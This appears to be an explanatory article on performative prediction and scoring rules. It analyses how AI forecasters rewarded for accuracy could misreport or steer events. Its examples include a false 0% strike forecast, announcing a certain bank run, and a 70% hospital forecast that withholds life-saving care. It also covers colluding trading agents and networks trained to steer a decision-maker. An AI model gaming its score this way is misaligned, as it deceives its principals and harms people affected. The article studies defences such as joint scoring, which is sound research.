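If ten agents buy the same contract, an exchange can't tell from the trades alone whether they are following a shared strategy or making the same mistake. Running one of them in a copy of the market without the others would help, because an agent that had only made a mistake should place much the same bet there. Encouraging traders to use different models would reduce shared errors, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an agent that had learned to punish its rivals. When Tran and Yu paired a model that matched price cuts with one that didn't, their test could still identify the model enforcing the high price.

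## Will a forecaster rewarded for accuracy try to influence the event?

Publishing a forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. For example, if a respected AI system announces that a bank is likely to fail, depositors may withdraw their money and bring the bank down. This differs from collusion among traders, which can keep a price away from the truth but doesn't change the event that the price refers to.

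The theory of proper scoring rules doesn't cover forecasters who can influence the event. As *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, McCarthy's 1956 paper assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person asking for the forecast could do so. Without that assumption, a forecaster can improve her score either by reporting the probability more accurately or by making the event easier to predict.

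### A false forecast that beats an honest one

Suppose a union is considering a strike, and workers are more likely to join if they expect it to happen. If a forecaster publishes a probability of p, the probability of a strike becomes 0.1 + 0.6p. An honest forecast must match the probability of a strike after publication, so p must equal 0.1 + 0.6p, which is true only when p is 25%.

If q is the actual probability of a strike, the expected Brier loss is still q(1 − q) from uncertainty plus (p − q)² from misreporting:

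| Published forecast | Actual probability | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from misreporting | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Here the forecaster's report changes q, so she can reduce the loss from uncertainty by making a strike unlikely. A forecast of 0% is false because the strike still has a 10% chance, but it nearly halves her expected loss.

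The logarithmic score doesn't solve the problem. It rules out a forecast of 0%, which would risk an infinite loss, but the best report is still only about 5%, and the chance of a strike after that report is 13%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper rule fails in some cases like this, even when there is only one self-consistent forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best report is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it gives an outcome a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

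The error is small if the forecaster has little influence. If a forecast of p made the probability of a strike 0.225 + 0.1p, the honest forecast would still be 25%, but the best report under the Brier score would be about 22%. When the effect is linear, as it is here, the best report is 0% or 100% if raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the event's probability by more than half a point.

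Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as being 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another. The cases were artificial, so we can't infer from them how large the errors would be in practice.

### Choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts

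An honest forecast can still cause harm. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers react to the forecast so that 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably save the bank.

If the AI is also willing to misreport, the formula in the example makes the problem worse, because the AI gets its lowest expected loss, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain. That announcement gives the run a 94.6% chance of happening. The best low forecast, around 3%, has an expected loss of 0.078.

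For events with two possible outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a proper rule that keeps the best report as close to the truth as she wants. The rule makes the penalty for misreporting large compared with the gain from moving the event. But the penalty for an error then varies enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and only a few cents near 50%. An AI trained with this rule might forecast poorly at probabilities where the penalty was small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every forecaster with a given amount of influence.

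### When training would reward influence

Turtel and colleagues trained their forecaster on questions that had already resolved. It couldn't change those outcomes, so it could raise its reward only by predicting them better.

Retraining a model on events that its own forecasts have affected can also produce honest forecasts. In the strike example, if a model always forecasts 0%, strikes happen 10% of the time. If its developer retrains it on those results, it will forecast 10%, which leads to strikes 16% of the time. The next version will forecast 16%, which leads to strikes 19.6% of the time, and later forecasts will approach 25%. The model never learns to hold the probability of a strike down, because each round of training treats the previous results as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such methods lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions.

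*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists four other ways a model could still learn to influence events. The model might consider several forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. It might learn to pursue high scores on historical data and keep doing so after deployment, when it can affect outcomes. Selection between models could favour those that influence events. Future developers might also use training methods that don't treat outcomes as fixed.

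To choose a forecast for its effect, a model must foresee how people will react to it. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows this exactly, a strong assumption for a bank run or an election. But selection can favor forecasts that influence events even when the models have no such foresight. An owner might run several bots, each forecasting strikes for its own group of readers, and keep the one with the best Brier score. A bot that always says 0% will tend to beat one that honestly says 25%, even if neither has any information about its readers.

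The strike formula could also be used as a simple test of a frozen language model. A researcher could put the formula in a prompt, tell the model that its forecast will be graded by Brier score, and ask for a forecast. A reply of 0% would suggest that the model was using its influence on the event to improve its score, especially if it gave 25% when asked for a self-consistent forecast.

### Bettors who can act on the event

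A market of many small traders has some protection, because no single trader can move the price very far. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, in a simple model, such a market's price ends up close to a self-consistent forecast. But some traders can affect the event directly, without moving the price.

Suppose an event has a 30% chance and a "Yes" share costs 30 cents. A trader who buys 1,000 shares pays $300 and expects to get $300 back. If she can raise the event's chance to 50%, she expects to get $500, so she expects to profit if doing this costs less than $200, even if she forecasts no better than anyone else. With 100,000 shares, raising the chance by one percentage point is worth $1,000. If she had bought "No" shares instead, she would profit by making the event less likely.

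The person with the best information can often also influence the event. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer who knows more than the public about a coming vote and can help decide it. According to *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019), the US Congress shut down a plan for markets on terrorism for fear that betting on attacks might give terrorists more reason to carry them out.

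Di and colleagues also note that voters could in theory change their votes to win bets, but that nobody had shown that this mattered in practice. An AI agent with a trading account and the ability to publish articles or send emails would have similar opportunities. But these studies are theoretical, and none documents an AI agent changing an event to win a bet.

### Paying for good outcomes as well as good forecasts

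Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, study how to reward accurate forecasts without rewarding harm. They call a scoring rule principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to act against the interests of the person or company that wants the forecasts (the principal). One of their examples of the danger is a company's internal market on whether it will release a product successfully, which could encourage sabotage.

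The Brier score isn't principal-aligned, meaning that it can reward a forecaster for harming the person she forecasts for. An employee who thinks that a product has a 70% chance of launching on time, and says so, has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. If she instead makes sure that the launch is late and forecasts 0%, her Brier loss is zero.

The company could instead pay her 1 point minus her Brier loss, plus a bonus of 1 point if the product launches on time. Her forecast doesn't affect the bonus, so honesty is still her best policy. If the chance of an on-time launch is q, an honest employee expects

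1 − q(1 − q) + q = 1 + q² points.

This is 1.49 points at 70%, compared with 1 point if she makes failure certain. She now earns more by helping the launch than by harming it.

The same idea works for deadlines. Under a simple squared penalty, a worker who predicts that a task will take six days but finishes it in five has a reason to wait a day before saying so. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, describe a family of scores that avoids this. If every task takes less than ten days, one member of the family is

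(10 − actual days)² − (actual days − predicted days)².

If the worker predicts six days, she earns 24 points for finishing in five, 16 for six and 8 for seven. Finishing sooner always earns her more points, and her best prediction is still the average time she expects to take.

Shi and colleagues show that, with n forecasters, a principal-aligned method can in the worst case cost roughly n times as much as one that ignores the risk of harm, or about 50 times as much for 50 employees.

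A common type of prediction market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. Each payment is the difference between two scores, so most of the scores cancel out when the company running the market adds up the payments, and the total stays small. But if the scores include a bonus for success, that cancels out too. An employee who lowers the forecast that a product will launch on time from 90% to 70% loses 0.08 points if it does and gains 0.32 if it doesn't. To stop her from wanting the launch to fail, the company would have to pay her a separate bonus, and do the same for every other trader.

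Companies may not always need such expensive rules, because employees also care about their salaries and how hard they have to work. Di and colleagues model two employees who trade on whether their own project will succeed. If working hard brings a large enough reward or burden outside the market, within certain limits, both forecast honestly and work exactly as hard as they would without a market. If it brings neither, they may misreport and slack off. So a small market may be safe when an employee could lose her job for sabotage. An AI agent has no salary to lose, although its developer could give it other rewards or penalties.

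### When forecasts choose the action

Some organisations might want to use forecasts to decide what to do. In a decision market, traders forecast what would happen under each option, and the organiser chooses the option with the best predicted outcome, so the forecasts influence the outcome by design.

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast can be accurate for these patients. If the AI predicts 90%, they receive extra care and their risk falls to 20%. If it predicts 20%, they don't receive extra care and their risk is 90%.

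A forecast of exactly 70% has the best expected score. It is just low enough that the patients don't get extra care, and its expected Brier loss is 0.13. At 71%, they would get the care and most would survive, but the expected loss would be about 0.42. An AI that chose its forecasts only for their score would therefore let far more patients die.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. If the AI honestly answered that 20% of patients would die with extra care and 90% without it, the hospital would provide the care, and the AI's expected loss would be 0.16. But if the AI falsely claimed that 95% would die with extra care, the hospital would withhold it, and the AI's honest forecast of 90% without extra care would have an expected loss of only 0.09. Nobody would discover the lie, because no patient would receive the extra care.

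Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with only one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the organiser will always choose the option she would prefer if she knew the truth. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using market-like methods for real decisions as a hard problem.

One remedy is for the hospital to make some decisions at random. If it withholds care from a random 5% of patients, it can multiply the AI's scores for those patients by 20 and divide its scores for everyone else by 0.95. The AI's expected score is then the sum of its scores for both forecasts, however often the hospital chooses each option, so the AI has no reason to steer the decision. But the hospital must deliberately give some patients the worse treatment, and making this rarer requires larger multipliers and more data.

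*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking about something the organiser can observe whichever option she chooses. A retailer deciding between two sites for a shop could ask for forecasts of how many pedestrians will pass each one. The retailer could score both forecasts without opening two shops, though pedestrian numbers are only a rough guide to sales.

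Another approach is to let the forecaster recommend an action and reward it according to how good the result is. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study which rules make it honestly report both the best action and the probabilities of that action's outcomes. Like the bonus for launching a product on time, this approach requires the organiser to say how much each outcome is worth. Hudson notes that setting these values is often difficult when the AI system has a broad range of effects.

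### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's own proposal is to use at least two forecasters and reward each only for being more accurate than the others:

joint score = own score − average score of the others.

These scores always add up to zero. If an outcome becomes easier to predict, everyone's accuracy improves equally and nobody gains. Forecasters also can't make a joint profit by colluding, because the total stays at zero.

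The organiser then uses the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the best option on that basis. In the hospital example, suppose both forecasters know the true risks and agree that 90% of patients will die without extra care. Using Brier losses, the results depend on what they say about patients who receive it:

| First forecaster | Second forecaster | Hospital's choice | First forecaster's expected joint score |
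|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Extra care | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | Extra care | −0.56 |
| 95% | 95% | No extra care | 0 |
| 20% | 95% | Extra care | +0.56 |

If only one forecaster lies, the lie no longer changes the decision and the liar loses points. If both lie, either can gain 0.56 points by telling the truth. Overstating the benefits of the worse option doesn't raise a forecaster's score either, because the hospital would choose that option and reveal the mistake.

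Hudson also proves a uniqueness theorem for symmetric rules, which treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike. If such a rule guarantees honest forecasts for the chosen action and leads the organiser to her preferred action, whatever her preferences are, it must have this zero-sum form, apart from an optional added amount that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. Hudson infers that honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. The theorem doesn't cover rules that build in the organiser's preferences, as Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach does.

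The guarantee is also weaker for options the organiser doesn't choose, because forecasters have no incentive to lie about them but little incentive to be accurate.

Competition by itself doesn't solve the original strike problem. If one forecaster honestly says 25% but only her rival's forecast of 0% is published, the strike has a 10% chance. The rival's expected loss is 0.10 and hers is 0.1125, so the rival wins by lying. Hudson's method avoids this by asking for a separate forecast for each possible response. The list of responses has to be detailed, because a forecast about "extra care" could still influence which treatment the doctors provide. The organiser can handle a long list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so a thousand options would require only about ten comparisons.

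A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes every forecaster knows the same true probabilities. Suppose both forecasters know that treatment A has a 10% death rate, but only the first knows that treatment B has a 20% death rate. The second thinks it is 50%. If both report what they believe, the hospital chooses A and they tie. But if the first says that B's death rate is 9%, the hospital chooses B and she beats her rival by 0.09 − 0.0121, or about 0.08 points. She has led the hospital to the worse treatment because she knows more about it than her rival does.

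### Training with the joint score

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Another network, randomly initialized, determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences read the forecasts and usually chose actions that seemed good. Training accounted for how each forecast would affect the decision, so it directly rewarded influence unless the joint score prevented this.

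With an ordinary score, the networks became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first, then dropped sharply because they were steering her towards predictable choices. Her results stopped improving at about the same time. With the joint score, both kinds of accuracy rose and her results kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer decisions and tried three ways of training this out of them. The first removed the reward for influence, as if the networks were training only on historical data. The second made each network compete with an exact copy of itself, which had nearly the same effect. The third switched off random parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts, then made these compete. This removed the steering faster and more completely than the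 first method, by a statistically significant margin. It also did better than competition between exact copies, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Hudson only compares the methods' speed in this small world, so we can't use it to estimate how much training a language model would need. The networks also didn't have to work out that their forecasts mattered, because the training algorithm calculated the effect for them. A language model might learn to avoid steering in the situations used for training and still steer elsewhere. The online discussion *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* raises this possibility but calls such narrow learning somewhat unnatural.
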